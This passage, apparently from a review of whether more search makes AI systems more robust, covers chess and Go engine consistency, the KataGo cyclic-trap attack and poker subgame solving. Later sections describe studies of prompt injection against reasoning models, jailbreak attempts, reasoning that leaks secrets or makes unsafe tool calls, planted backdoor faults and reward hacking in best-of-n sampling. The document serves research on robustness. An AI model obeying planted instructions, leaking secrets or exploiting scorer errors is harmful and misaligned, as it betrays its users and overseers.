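This gives a factor of about 6,000 for r = 3 and 160 for r = 6.6. Starting from 400 nodes, Leela would need between 64,000 and 2.4 million nodes per position, if the trend held that far.

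This improvement is slow relative to the added computation, but the searches are practical to run. At AlphaZero's speed of 80,000 positions per second, searching 2.4 million nodes takes half a minute. Searching a thousand times as many nodes would reduce failures by a factor of 38 to 530. The engine would become much more consistent, but never perfectly so as long as the power law held.

The extrapolation is rough because it extends a trend from an eightfold range of node counts to a range of several thousandfold, and because the failure rates for large gaps are small and rounded. Using the figures for 100 and 3,200 nodes instead, cutting the failure rates a hundredfold would take roughly 290 to 25,000 times as many nodes.

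It also applies only to recommended moves, and consistency under board transformations seems to improve more slowly. Fluri and colleagues ran a smaller test of transformations with 1,600 nodes, four times the usual number. Gaps above 0.05 fell from 20.2% to 15.0%, and gaps above 0.25 from 0.6% to 0.4%. One possible reason for the slower improvement is that the search before a recommended move covers many of the same positions as the search after it, whereas rotating the board gives the network unfamiliar inputs throughout the tree.

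Failure rates also depend on which positions the testers choose. With the engine searching 1,600 nodes, Fluri and colleagues used a genetic algorithm that repeatedly altered and recombined the pawnless positions that produced the largest gaps. It found up to nine times as many severe failures as random sampling. Average consistency is therefore a poor predictor of how an engine will perform against someone who looks for its weaknesses, as people have done with Go programs.

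### Consistency in Stockfish

Fluri and colleagues also tested Stockfish, which uses a form of alpha-beta search. The version they used could evaluate positions with either a small neural network or an older hand-written formula. The formula is less accurate, so Stockfish needed 4.1 million nodes to match Leela's strength with the formula, but only 81,000 with the network. They also ran Stockfish with the formula at 81,000 nodes. The table shows how often two scores that should have matched differed by more than 0.25.

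| Rule | Network, 81,000 nodes | Formula, 81,000 nodes | Formula, 4.1 million nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended moves | 5.1% | 4.4% | 1.6% |
| Position mirroring | 4.7% | 4.5% | 1.4% |
| Forced moves | 2.8% | 5.6% | 1.7% |
| Board transformations | 3.6% | 12.4% | 1.2% |

The last two columns compare the same program at two search budgets. Searching about 50 times as many nodes cut failures to roughly a third for three of the rules and to a tenth for board transformations. This clearly shows that added search makes an alpha-beta engine more consistent, though the improvement again takes much more computation.

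The table also shows that a better evaluation can make an engine much stronger without a matching gain in consistency. With 81,000 nodes each, the network would win most games against the formula, but it is no more consistent on recommended moves or mirroring. When the formula searches 4.1 million nodes, it is about as strong as the network with 81,000, and its judgments contradict one another less often. These percentages aren't comparable with Leela's, because Stockfish more readily reports a win or loss as certain, which widens the gaps.

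In 2023, Méndez and colleagues tested Stockfish against similar rules on more than 40,000 positions and found noticeable failures for every rule, according to *Beyond Accuracy* (2025). They searched only 10 plies deep and included many randomly generated positions. A 2025 replication by Martin, Khelladi and colleagues, *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, got the same results under the same conditions. They then used positions from real games, deeper searches and other versions of Stockfish, and found it much more consistent. They report that for every position, the differences disappeared once the search was deep enough.

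That depth can be large. In a position from one of Magnus Carlsen's games, Stockfish's 20-ply search put White 0.66 pawns ahead. When the researchers swapped the two sides' pieces, the score should have been −0.66, but Stockfish returned −2.17, a decisive advantage for Black.

Martin and colleagues traced most of the differences to the order in which Stockfish searches moves. Pure alpha-beta search returns the same value in any order, but Stockfish also uses heuristics to cut or shorten lines, and it tends to search moves late in its list less thoroughly. Mirroring the board can change the order, and with it the lines Stockfish searches. The researchers call this a feature rather than a bug, because searching every line equally would make Stockfish far weaker, but it is still an inconsistency in the sense used here.

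Their finding is compatible with the power law for Leela. If every position becomes consistent at some depth, but some need far more depth than others, the share of inconsistent positions falls gradually as the search budget grows. They tested thousands of positions, so the claim that every position has such a depth is a generalisation.

### When searching more makes the move worse

In chess, then, deeper search improves both strength and consistency on average, but minimax does not guarantee this. Around 1980 Donald Beal and Dana Nau independently studied idealised games and found that deeper minimax searches could lead to worse decisions. Minimax gives the correct value when its inputs are exact, but when they are estimates, the result can be less accurate than the estimates themselves.

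To see how this can happen, suppose every position has two legal moves, draws are impossible, and the values of the two resulting positions are independent. A position is lost for the player to move only if both moves lead to positions won for the opponent. The share q of lost positions stays the same at every level of the tree if q = (1 − q)², which gives q of about 38.2%.

Now suppose the evaluation misjudges 1% of positions. One ply further up, the program mistakes a lost position for a won one if the evaluation has misjudged either of the two positions that follow, so it makes this mistake about 2% of the time. It mistakes a won position for a lost one about 1% of the time if only one move wins, and almost never if both do. On average the error grows, reaching about 7.5% after ten plies, so the program would have judged the position better by evaluating it directly.

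Nau demonstrated the problem in *board splitting*, a game invented by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The game starts with a square board filled randomly with 1s and 0s. One player cuts the board vertically into equal parts and keeps one, the other cuts that part horizontally and keeps one, and they continue until a single square remains. The horizontal player wins if that square contains a 1. Counting the 1s on the remaining board is a fairly accurate evaluation, and it becomes more accurate as the board shrinks. But on large enough boards, programs that used this count chose worse moves when they searched deeper.

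*A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax* (Abramson, 1985) gives two reasons why chess mostly avoids pathology, in which searching deeper makes minimax less reliable. First, the values of neighbouring positions are far from independent, since a player who is a rook ahead is still a rook ahead after most moves. Second, chess games can end early, so a deeper search finds more checkmates and forced wins. The values of these positions are exact, which offsets the errors that minimax adds elsewhere.

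Abramson tested the effect of exact values in board splitting. If a board contains a complete row of 1s, the horizontal player can always keep the part with that row, and so is certain to win. Abramson wrote an evaluation that recognised this pattern and a few similar ones and otherwise counted 1s as before. With the new evaluation, deeper search was no longer harmful in any of the settings where it had been harmful with the simple count. The experiment supports the explanation but doesn't show which of the two reasons matters more in chess.

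Nguyen and Ramanujan cite later work by Nau and colleagues, who found that search pathology was not widespread in real games but did appear in some parts of chess. Nau and colleagues also found that it is worst when there are many legal moves, neighbouring positions have unrelated values and the evaluation has few distinct levels.

### Pathology in Monte Carlo tree search

Nguyen and Ramanujan asked whether UCT, the basic form of Monte Carlo tree search, has the same weakness. They invented *critical win-loss games*, in which every position is either won or lost for the player to move. In a won position, one randomly chosen move keeps the win, and each other move loses it with probability γ, the *critical rate*. In a lost position, every move loses. Every move from a won position therefore keeps the win if γ is 0, and only one does if γ is 1. Because the true value of every position is known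 in advance, they can build very large games and still check each decision.

They proved that when γ is 1, UCT with a budget of N nodes shows pathology if its exploration constant c satisfies

$$c \ge \sqrt{\frac{N^3}{2\log N}}$$

This is true even with a perfect evaluation. With a constant this large, UCT spreads its visits evenly over all moves and fills in the tree level by level. It then scores a move by the average value of everything below it. The table shows the share of positions won for the player who is choosing, in a game with two moves per position and γ = 1.

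| Plies below the first move | After the winning move | After the losing move | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 50 points |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 25 points |
| 3 | 75% | 62.5% | 12.5 points |
| 4 | 37.5% | 31.25% | 6.25 points |

A search that stops after looking at both moves picks the right one. Each further level halves the difference, and most positions in the tree are on its deepest levels, so the two averages become harder to tell apart. With b moves per position, each level multiplies the difference by 1 − γ(1 − 1/b). The difference therefore shrinks fastest when there are many moves and most of them are mistakes.

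The theorem requires a very large exploration constant, about 330 for a budget of 100 nodes and about 230,000 for 10,000 nodes, whereas a programmer might ordinarily choose a value near 1. But in experiments the problem appeared at much lower values. Nguyen and Ramanujan generated 500 games for each setting, cut off at 50 plies, and gave UCT between 10 and 100,000 nodes. They modelled its evaluation errors on Stockfish's. With γ = 1, more search led to worse decisions at every exploration constant they tried. With γ = 0.9, this happened mainly when there were many moves and UCT explored widely, and with γ = 0.5 it almost disappeared. Alpha-beta search had a similar problem when γ was 0.7 or more.

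They also estimated critical rates in chess, using about 20,000 positions from 10 plies into games and another 20,000 or so from 36 plies in. They used a 20-ply Stockfish search to estimate which side was winning, and 19-ply searches to find how many of the available moves would reverse that assessment. In 40% to 50% of the positions, more than 90% of the available moves would reverse it. Later in the game, most positions had a critical rate either below 0.1 or above 0.9.

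These figures probably overstate the risk of search going wrong in chess. The researchers used only the sign of Stockfish's score, so a move that changed it from +0.1 to −0.1 counted as giving up a win, even though both positions are probably drawn. Chess also mixes positions with high and low critical rates, whereas the artificial games kept the rate constant. And network-guided programs such as AlphaZero don't spread their visits evenly.

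Nguyen and Ramanujan left open whether this kind of pathology occurs outside artificial games. Fritz's matches are good evidence that it isn't usual for minimax-style search in chess, since the deeper copy scored more than 60% at every depth. But a match score is an average over thousands of positions, and deeper search could still lead to worse moves in some of them. Nguyen and Ramanujan recommend that anyone using UCT in a new field first plot its accuracy against its search budget to check that more search helps there.

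## Whether more search makes a system harder to exploit

A program can improve on average while keeping a few serious weaknesses. Researchers estimate how exploitable it is by building opponents that look for those weaknesses.

### Training an opponent to find weaknesses

Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, describe a general way to do this. If a program never changes, its opponent can treat it as part of the environment and use ordinary reinforcement learning to find a good way to play against it. Their learned opponent uses AlphaZero-style training and tree search, but it consults the target program to predict the target's replies.

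They checked the method on games small enough to solve exactly. In Leduc poker, a very simple form of poker, a strong strategy beat one of their trained agents by only 0.72 points per game, which made the agent look much less exploitable than it was. The best possible opponent would have won 2.39 points per game, slightly more than it would win from a player who acts at random. The learned opponent won 2.23.

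A strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play has the same exploitability as a program that always resigns. Timbers and colleagues therefore suggest also asking how much training an opponent needs before it can win.

### The attack on KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked KataGo, which is built on AlphaZero's methods and was then the strongest open-source Go program. They trained *adversarial policies*, players that learn to beat one particular opponent without learning to play well in general. They could run KataGo's network on any position, but the attack did not use its weights.

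The adversary began with a random network and played against a frozen copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to choose KataGo's replies. An untrained adversary would have lost every game to the full program, so the researchers first matched it against early versions of KataGo. As its win rate rose, they moved to later versions and then to versions with more search.

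Training the first adversary took only 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. When KataGo played without search, the adversary won 99.9% of games. It did so by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game in a position that the computer scoring rules gave to the adversary. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change. The first adversary lost all 1,000 games against this defended version, so the researchers trained another with about 14% of KataGo's training computation.

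The second adversary found the *cyclic trap*. In Go, connected stones of one colour form a group, and the opponent captures the group by filling the last empty point next to it. The adversary gets KataGo to build a ring of connected stones around a small group of the adversary's stones, then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside, but it plays elsewhere until the adversary captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

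The adversary beats KataGo, a program that beats professionals, but loses to amateurs. An amateur can see that the ring is in danger and capture the small group in time. Without the trap, the adversary plays badly, because its training rewarded only what worked against KataGo.

The adversary used 600 visits per move in the following matches. The two columns give its win rate against KataGo with and without the extra rule about passing.

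| KataGo's visits per move | With the passing rule | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% of 1,048 games | 100% of 1,000 games |
| 4,096 | 95.7% of 1,052 games | 97.3% of 1,000 games |
| 1,000,000 | not tested | 82% of 50 games |
| 10,000,000 | not tested | 72% of 50 games |

More search clearly helps KataGo, which wins 2.7% of games at 4,096 visits and 28% at ten million (right-hand column). But the improvement takes about 2,400 times the computation, and at 4,096 visits KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a fast home computer. If KataGo's odds kept improving at the same rate per doubling, cutting the adversary's win rate to 4% would take roughly 200,000 times more search than that, or more than 20 years per move. This extrapolation is rough, since with 50 games the adversary's true win rate at ten million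 visits could be between about 58% and 84%.

Results for AlphaZero are similar. Wang and colleagues report that the opponent trained by Timbers and colleagues beat a replica of AlphaZero in 90% of Go games when the replica didn't search and 65% when it used 800 visits per move. They estimate that with 800 visits per move, the replica plays at least as well as a top-200 professional. The programs and the attacks differ, so these figures don't show which program benefits more from search.

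The adversary itself did best against KataGo when it used 128 to 600 visits, and more search didn't help. People can use its plan without any computer search. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the plan from the adversary's games and beat a top KataGo bot in more than 90% of their online games. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, and he beat both KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 visits per move.

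### Three attempts to defend Go programs

All this might reflect a single gap in KataGo's training that more training could fill. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences that all change the network's weights.

KataGo's developer had already adopted one of these defences. From December 2022, a small share of KataGo's training games, at first 0.08%, began from positions that contained the trap. The original adversary soon stopped winning. For another defence, the researchers ran nine rounds of training. In each round, KataGo trained against the latest adversary, and then a new adversary trained against the improved KataGo.

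The last defence replaced the type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small patches of the board. Its developer suspected that such a network learns a local rule for whether a group is safe, which fails for large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program reached the level of top human players at about 32,768 visits per move.

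The first two defences worked well against the adversaries that KataGo had trained on. But when the researchers trained new adversaries against the defended programs, they found successful attacks on all of them.

| Program under attack | Kind of attack | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 91% | | |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | | 65% | 27% |
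| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | | 75% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, from the last round | | 59% | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, with an elongated ring | 81% | 4% | |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | | | 78% |

The percentages are the adversaries' win rates, and the visit counts are for the program under attack. Training the adversaries that beat the KataGo versions took between 5% and 26% of the computation used to train their targets. The transformer had far less training than KataGo, so the 78% win rate against it is weaker evidence about what a fully trained transformer would do. But it shows that changing the type of network isn't enough to remove the weakness.

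The nine rounds of training made KataGo weaker in ordinary play. At 4,096 visits each, the original KataGo beat the defended version in 66% of games. The defended version was still harder to beat with the old trap, which is another reason not to treat playing strength as a measure of exploitability.

### How fast search overcomes an attack

Tseng and colleagues define *inference-compute robustness* as the rate at which a program's win rate against an adversary rises as the program searches more. They propose using the slowest rate among all the adversaries considered as a single figure for the program.

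The rate differs widely between two attacks on the same network, the version of KataGo that went through nine rounds. The win rate of the attack with the elongated ring falls from 81% to 4% between 512 and 4,096 visits, or about 26 percentage points per doubling of search. The win rate of the attack from the last round falls from 59% to 42% between 4,096 and 65,536 visits, or about 4 points per doubling. The comparison is rough because win rates can't keep falling steadily once they approach zero.

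The researchers also compared each adversary with a superhuman opponent, a copy of the target program on a fixed search budget. The defended programs needed more search to beat the strongest adversaries, which have almost no general skill at Go, than to beat copies of themselves.

Both attacks build a ring, but they provoke different mistakes, which probably explains why one fades so quickly. In the attack that fades, KataGo fills the last empty point next to its own stones, and the adversary captures them on the next move. KataGo has to search only slightly ahead to find the capture. The loss also comes soon after the mistake in the table's gift attack, which becomes much less effective when KataGo searches more. In that attack, KataGo gives up two stones as if it could capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture.

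In the more durable attacks, KataGo can make its mistake long before the capture, while the ring still has many empty points around it. The network rates the ring as safe in the positions that follow, so searching a few moves deeper only adds more wrong estimates. Tseng and colleagues conclude that these networks fail to represent cyclic shapes, which amateurs easily learn to recognise. No experiment isolates this as the reason for the different rates, but it is consistent with the games.

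A simple model shows why more evaluations may not help. Suppose every estimate in a search contains the same error b, along with a random error of typical size σ that is independent from one position to the next. The average of N estimates then has an expected squared error of

$$b^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{N}$$

If b is 0.5 and σ is 0.3, one estimate has an expected squared error of 0.34. Averaging 400 estimates reduces it to 0.2502, and more averaging cannot reduce it below 0.25. Silver and colleagues suggested that averaging lets many of a network's errors cancel, but this works only for errors that differ between positions. A real tree search can do better than this averaging model because some lines reach the capture and reveal the true result. But the same network also determines which moves get the most visits, so the search may rarely follow those lines.

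The trap resembles a fortress in chess, where an engine can keep a stable but wrong score as it searches deeper. While KataGo's estimate stays above 99%, its evaluations before and after each move agree, so a test that looks only for contradictions between successive positions would find little wrong until near the end. Consistency therefore doesn't guarantee that a program is hard to exploit, even if it searches heavily.

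The transformer's defeat suggests that the convolutional network isn't the main cause. The transformer misjudged cyclic positions even on boards as small as 11 by 11. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play training instead, since a program that only plays itself may never meet an opponent that sets the trap.

### When the opponent has hidden information

Go players can see the whole board, so a program can search forward from the current position without considering what would have happened if the opponent had played differently earlier. In poker, where players can't see each other's cards, searching this way can produce very poor play even if the program calculates perfectly.

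Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, use a game called Coin Toss to explain the problem. A fair coin is tossed, and only one of the two players, here called Ann and Ben, sees how it lands. Ann sees the coin and can either sell it or play on. On average, selling earns her $0.50 if the coin landed heads and costs her $0.50 if it landed tails. If she plays on, Ben guesses how the coin landed. Ann pays him $1 if he is right, and he pays her $1 if he is wrong. Ben can also forfeit and pay $1 without guessing, but this is never a good idea.

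Suppose Ben guesses heads with probability p and otherwise guesses tails. Playing on is worth 1 − 2p to Ann when she has heads and 2p − 1 when she has tails. She can choose the better option each time, so her best average result is

$$\tfrac12\max(0.5,\;1-2p)+\tfrac12\max(-0.5,\;2p-1)$$

If p is 25%, this comes to zero. Ben can't do better, because Ann can always average zero by selling every coin. So he should guess heads 25% of the time, and for any other p the formula gives his exploitability.

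If the values of selling are reversed, so that selling costs Ann $0.50 on heads and earns her $0.50 on tails, Ben's best strategy is to guess heads 75% of the time, even though the rules and payoffs of the guessing stage haven't changed. His best strategy therefore depends on the value of an option that Ann has already turned down when he chooses.

Poker programs often begin with a rough strategy for the whole game, called a *blueprint*. During play, they use *subgame solving* to calculate a better strategy for the part of the game they have reached. Subgame solving is a form of added search because the blueprint stays fixed while the program calculates.

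Under the blueprint in Brown and Sandholm's example, Ann plays on 75% of the time with heads and 50% of the time with tails. Ben guesses heads half the time, guesses tails a quarter of the time and forfeits otherwise. Ann's best response to Ben's strategy is to sell heads and play on with tails, which earns her $0.50 on average.

*Unsafe subgame solving* assumes that Ann has followed the blueprint. In that case, 60% of the coins that reach Ben are heads:

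$$\frac{0.5\times0.75}{0.5\times0.75+0.5\times0.5}=0.6$$

Ben's best reply is to guess heads every time. This is the exact solution to the problem as stated, so extra computing time wouldn't change it. But Ann can depart from the blueprint. If she sells whenever the coin lands heads and plays on whenever it lands tails, she earns $0.50 half the time and $1 the other half, for an average of $0.75. The calculation was meant to improve Ben's play, but it raises his exploitability from $0.50 to $0.75.

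*Safe subgame solving* prevents this by giving Ann an imaginary alternative. Before Ben guesses, she may leave the guessing stage and collect what playing on would have earned her against the blueprint, which is $0 with heads and $0.50 with tails. If Ben always guessed heads, she would leave with heads and stay with tails, so always guessing heads no longer solves the problem. To make staying no better than leaving, Ben needs

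$$1-2p\le 0\quad\text{and}\quad 2p-1\le 0.5$$

He must therefore guess heads between 50% and 75% of the time if he never forfeits. Anywhere in that range, his exploitability is between $0.25 and $0.50, which is no worse than the blueprint's. This method, called *Resolving*, guarantees that he won't do worse, but it may not improve his play, since the blueprint is also a solution.

A variant called *Maxmargin* makes the smaller of Ben's two improvements over the blueprint as large as possible. With it, Ben guesses heads 62.5% of the time. Brown and Sandholm's own refinement, *Reach subgame solving*, also accounts for what Ann gave up to reach the guessing stage. With heads, she could have sold the coin for $0.50. Ben can therefore let her expected payoff from playing with heads rise as high as $0.50 without giving her a reason to play on instead of selling, and concentrate on defending against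 tails. If selling ends the game immediately, adding this allowance to Maxmargin lowers his probability of guessing heads to 50%.

| How Ben chooses | Guesses heads | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 50%, with 25% forfeits | $0.50 |
| Unsafe solving | 100% | $0.75 |
| Maxmargin | 62.5% | $0.375 |
| Maxmargin with the Reach allowance | 50% | $0.25 |
| Perfect play | 25% | $0 |

Brown and Sandholm also compared these methods in nine versions of simplified poker, measuring exploitability in thousandths of a big blind per hand. (A big blind is a compulsory bet that sets the stakes.) Unsafe solving reduced exploitability in eight versions, each time by more than Resolving did. In the ninth, it raised exploitability from 41 to 397, while Resolving reduced it to 23 and the best of the new methods reduced it to 9. This happened with the most detailed of the three blueprints they tried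 for that game, so a better starting strategy did not prevent the failure.

These methods were a key part of Libratus, the first program to beat top human players at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. They show that added search can make a poker program much harder to exploit if the calculation allows for an opponent who adapts. Unsafe solving doesn't allow for this, so it can fail even with perfect evaluations, whereas KataGo's failures come from misjudging board positions.

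### Longer reasoning and hostile inputs

A language model has no score for perfect play, so researchers can't calculate its exploitability in the same sense. Instead, they measure how often an attacker can make it break an instruction or produce a wrong answer.

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues did this with OpenAI's early reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025). They varied how much the models reasoned but did not train them against the attacks, so their experiments test added search. In the simplest tasks, a model had to solve a math problem while ignoring a marked passage that the attacker controlled. The attacker tried to make the model give a particular wrong answer, such as 42 or seven times the correct number.

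With the attacker's effort held fixed, the attack's success rate usually fell toward zero as the model reasoned longer. This also happened in most settings where the model answered questions using web pages with planted instructions. In some of the mathematics tests, however, a little more reasoning made the attack more successful at first. With very little reasoning, the model apparently couldn't follow the attacker's instructions either.

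Longer reasoning also helped against a fixed collection of known attacks that seek harmful information, but it made little difference when an automated attacker could keep rewording its requests. The attacker often found a wording that the model could answer helpfully without clearly breaking the rules. Extra reasoning can help a model follow a rule, but it can't settle what an ambiguous rule forbids. Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge, who may apply a clear law more reliably with more time but can't remove its loopholes.

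Forty people also tried to make o1-preview break its content rules, without knowing which of five reasoning levels they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level, 15.6 to 16.8 at the middle levels, and 22.6 at the highest. When the researchers tried the successful prompts on the other levels, the prompts worked 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest, but the rates at the top three levels were almost the same. Against people who could adapt their attacks, more reasoning made the model moderately harder to exploit, but it was still far from secure.

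Raising the requested level of reasoning made attacks succeed less often on average. But at every level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often on average in the 5% of cases with the most reasoning than in typical cases. Zaremba and colleagues think the model was stuck in unproductive loops in these cases.

The finding that attack success tends to zero also assumes a fixed amount of effort from the attacker, whereas exploitability depends on the best possible attacker. When the researchers gave the attacker unlimited control over part of the model's internal input, the attack succeeded nearly every time. Ordinary users don't have that control, but the result shows that resisting a few attacks doesn't mean a model would resist the strongest one.

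*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) therefore measures attacks by the computation they require, much as Tseng and colleagues measure how much training an adversary needs. Across ten language models, attacks that used computationally intensive optimisation were less effective against larger models, but size had limited impact on attacks that reuse templates and need little computation. Size is a property of the trained model, so this isn't evidence about added search. It does show that a defence can look strong against one kind of attacker and do little against another who uses less computation.

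### When the attacker can see or use the reasoning

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) tested 12 open reasoning models with reasoning budgets of 100 to 16,000 tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes). A program cut the reasoning off at the limit or made it continue, so each model's weights were the same at every budget.

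Judging only the final answer gave results that mostly agreed with those of Zaremba and colleagues. One model, QwQ-32B, ignored planted instructions about 35% of the time on the smallest reasoning budget and 75% on the largest. Its success at keeping a secret rose from about 60% to 80%. Longer reasoning made little difference to whether the models refused harmful requests.

The results reversed when Wu and colleagues judged the reasoning itself. For a model called R1-Qwen-14B, the share of reasoning texts free of material from planted instructions fell from about 90% to below 20% as the budget grew. A longer text has more places for something to go wrong. If each token has an independent chance p of containing forbidden material, the chance that a text of L tokens contains some is

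$$1-(1-p)^L$$

With p at 0.01%, this is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. Real tokens aren't independent, but adding tokens to a text still can't remove a secret that has already appeared in it.

The harm from unsafe content in a model's reasoning depends on what the attacker wants. If the model mentions a planted instruction in its reasoning and then ignores it, the attacker gains nothing. But if the reasoning contains a password, an attacker who can read the reasoning has the password even when the final answer leaves it out.

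Hiding the reasoning doesn't solve the problem if the model can use tools while it reasons. In a test with simulated tools, a model called Phi-4-reason avoided unsafe tool calls every time with a budget of 100 tokens and about 87% of the time with 8,000. This was a small demonstration with models that had no built-in tools, so the figure may not apply to working agents. The underlying problem probably does, because an agent with a larger budget can take more actions before it reaches its answer, any of which could be a mistake. An agent can't always undo an action the way a chess engine can discard a bad line after examining it.

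### What the model must already recognise

Zaremba and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped less against images that an attacker had altered to mislead a model. Such images fooled a version of o1 with vision 46% of the time at first and 39% of the time at the highest reasoning level. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) proposes an explanation much like the one for Go, which is that extra computation should help more when training has prepared the model for the kinds of features in the attack.

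The researchers tested three related models that had received different amounts of training on altered images. Each model had to name a property of an object, such as its shape, while an attacker adjusted the image step by step to force a wrong answer. As a crude way of adding computation, the researchers repeated a sentence that contained the correct answer and an instruction to trust the text over the image. The table gives the average number of steps the attacker needed when it was allowed to make large changes to the image.

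| Training on altered images | No sentence | One sentence | Five copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Light | 6.7 | 8.0 | 9.2 |
| Extensive | 25.4 | 50.8 | 63.2 |

The model with extensive training gained far more than the others. With smaller changes to the images, the lightly trained model also seemed to benefit, rising from 18.8 to 27.2 steps, although the margins of error were wide. Because repeating a sentence is a poor substitute for reasoning, McDonald and colleagues also tested a reasoning model. Reasoning for thousands of tokens about each image made it significantly more robust only after they had trained its image-processing component on altered images.

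A vision system that misreads an image gives the reasoning wrong facts, just as a Go network that misreads a ring of stones gives the search wrong estimates. In both cases, added search helps much more when the network has already learned to represent what the attacker uses.

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, also find that reasoning gives only partial protection. They put nine leading reasoning models under pressure over several turns of conversation. Most held to their answers better than ordinary models did, but misleading suggestions worked on all nine. Self-doubt and giving in to social pressure accounted for half of the failures. A defence that relies on a model's confidence works for ordinary models but failed for these, because long reasoning had made them overconfident. Their advantage over ordinary models may also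 come partly from their training.

The form of the reasoning may matter too. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied eight models on six sets of tasks. Models that reason in compressed internal vectors were generally easier to attack than those that write their reasoning out. The two kinds of model also differ in their training, so the result doesn't show that writing more text would fix the weakness. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), extra reasoning also failed to remove faults that researchers had deliberately planted during training. One fault worked about 80% of the time at every reasoning budget, and another weakened at moderate budgets but returned at larger ones.

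## Whether search pursues the intended goal or the score it is given

A program's own search can find inputs that the program misjudges, even without an attacker looking for them, because it looks for whatever scores highest and some things score high by mistake. A chess engine looks for moves with high evaluations, and a system that samples many answers looks for the one its scorer rates best. These scores stand in for what people want, such as a win or a correct answer. Searching more finds higher scores, but whether it finds better moves or answers depends on the errors in the scoring.

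### Choosing the best of a hundred

Suppose a system has 100 candidate answers, each with a true value V drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scorer adds an independent error X from the same distribution, and the system receives only the total, U = V + X.

The variances of value and error add, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.5, so the winner's score averages about 3.5. Value and error have equal variance, so on average each makes up half of that score, and the winner's true value averages about 1.8. With a perfect scorer, the winner's true value would average about 2.5.

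Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. If value and error are independent and normal with mean zero, then

$$\mathbb{E}[V\mid U=u]=u\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Var}(X)}$$

Doubling the standard deviation of the error raises the winner's average score to 5.6 and lowers its true value to 1.1. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value.

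When errors are normally distributed, the candidate with the highest score is usually worth less than its score, but more search still helps. With 10,000 candidates, the top scorer has an average score of 5.4 and an average true value of 2.7.

### Rare, very large errors

*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (Thomas and Kwa, 2023) explains why normally distributed errors do so little harm. Extreme draws from a normal distribution are very rare. Fewer than 1% of the draws that are at least four standard deviations above the mean are also at least five above it. A very high total therefore usually combines a fairly large value with a fairly large error, because either one alone would have to be far more extreme to reach the same total.

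Errors behave differently when their distribution is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the chance of an error larger than x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. A very high score is then most likely to come from a single very large error, and the candidate's true value may be ordinary.

For example, a scorer might be exactly right about 999 answers in 1,000 and overrate the remaining one by at least 10 points. One in ten of these errors exceeds 100 points, one in a hundred exceeds 1,000, and so on. The table compares the average true value of the winner under this scorer and under the noisy scorer above.

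| Candidates | Normal errors | Rare bonuses |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

With 10,000 candidates, about ten have bonuses, and the largest bonus nearly always decides the winner, so selection does no better than picking an answer at random. Yet this scorer is almost perfect on typical answers and is the better of the two for choosing among 100 candidates. Testing a scorer on typical answers, or with a small search budget, can't show how well it will work with a large one.

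Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general version. If value and error are independent, and the error's tail is heavy and sufficiently heavier than the value's, then

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\mathbb{E}[V\mid V+X\ge t]=\mathbb{E}[V]$$

So demanding an ever higher score eventually gains nothing. But if the error's tail is light enough and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without limit.

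Kwa and colleagues also examined two *reward models*, networks trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to score a language model's answers. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, and a search for text with unusually high scores found only modest ones. This is mildly reassuring about those two models, but the good result requires independent errors, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that real errors are independent. A commenter on the 2023 post gives the example of smiling faces, which ordinarily indicate happy people but wouldn't in a world full of smiling dummies. When errors depend on the kind of answer, selection can do worse on average than a random choice, which can't happen with independent errors.

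### Best-of-n sampling

In *best-of-n* sampling, a language model writes n answers and the system returns the one that a reward model scores highest, so a larger n means more search. More search can't produce an answer that the language model would never write, but it can make a rare answer common. If the language model gives a particular faulty answer once in 10,000 attempts on average, and the reward model scores that answer above all others, best-of-10,000 will return it about 63% of the time.

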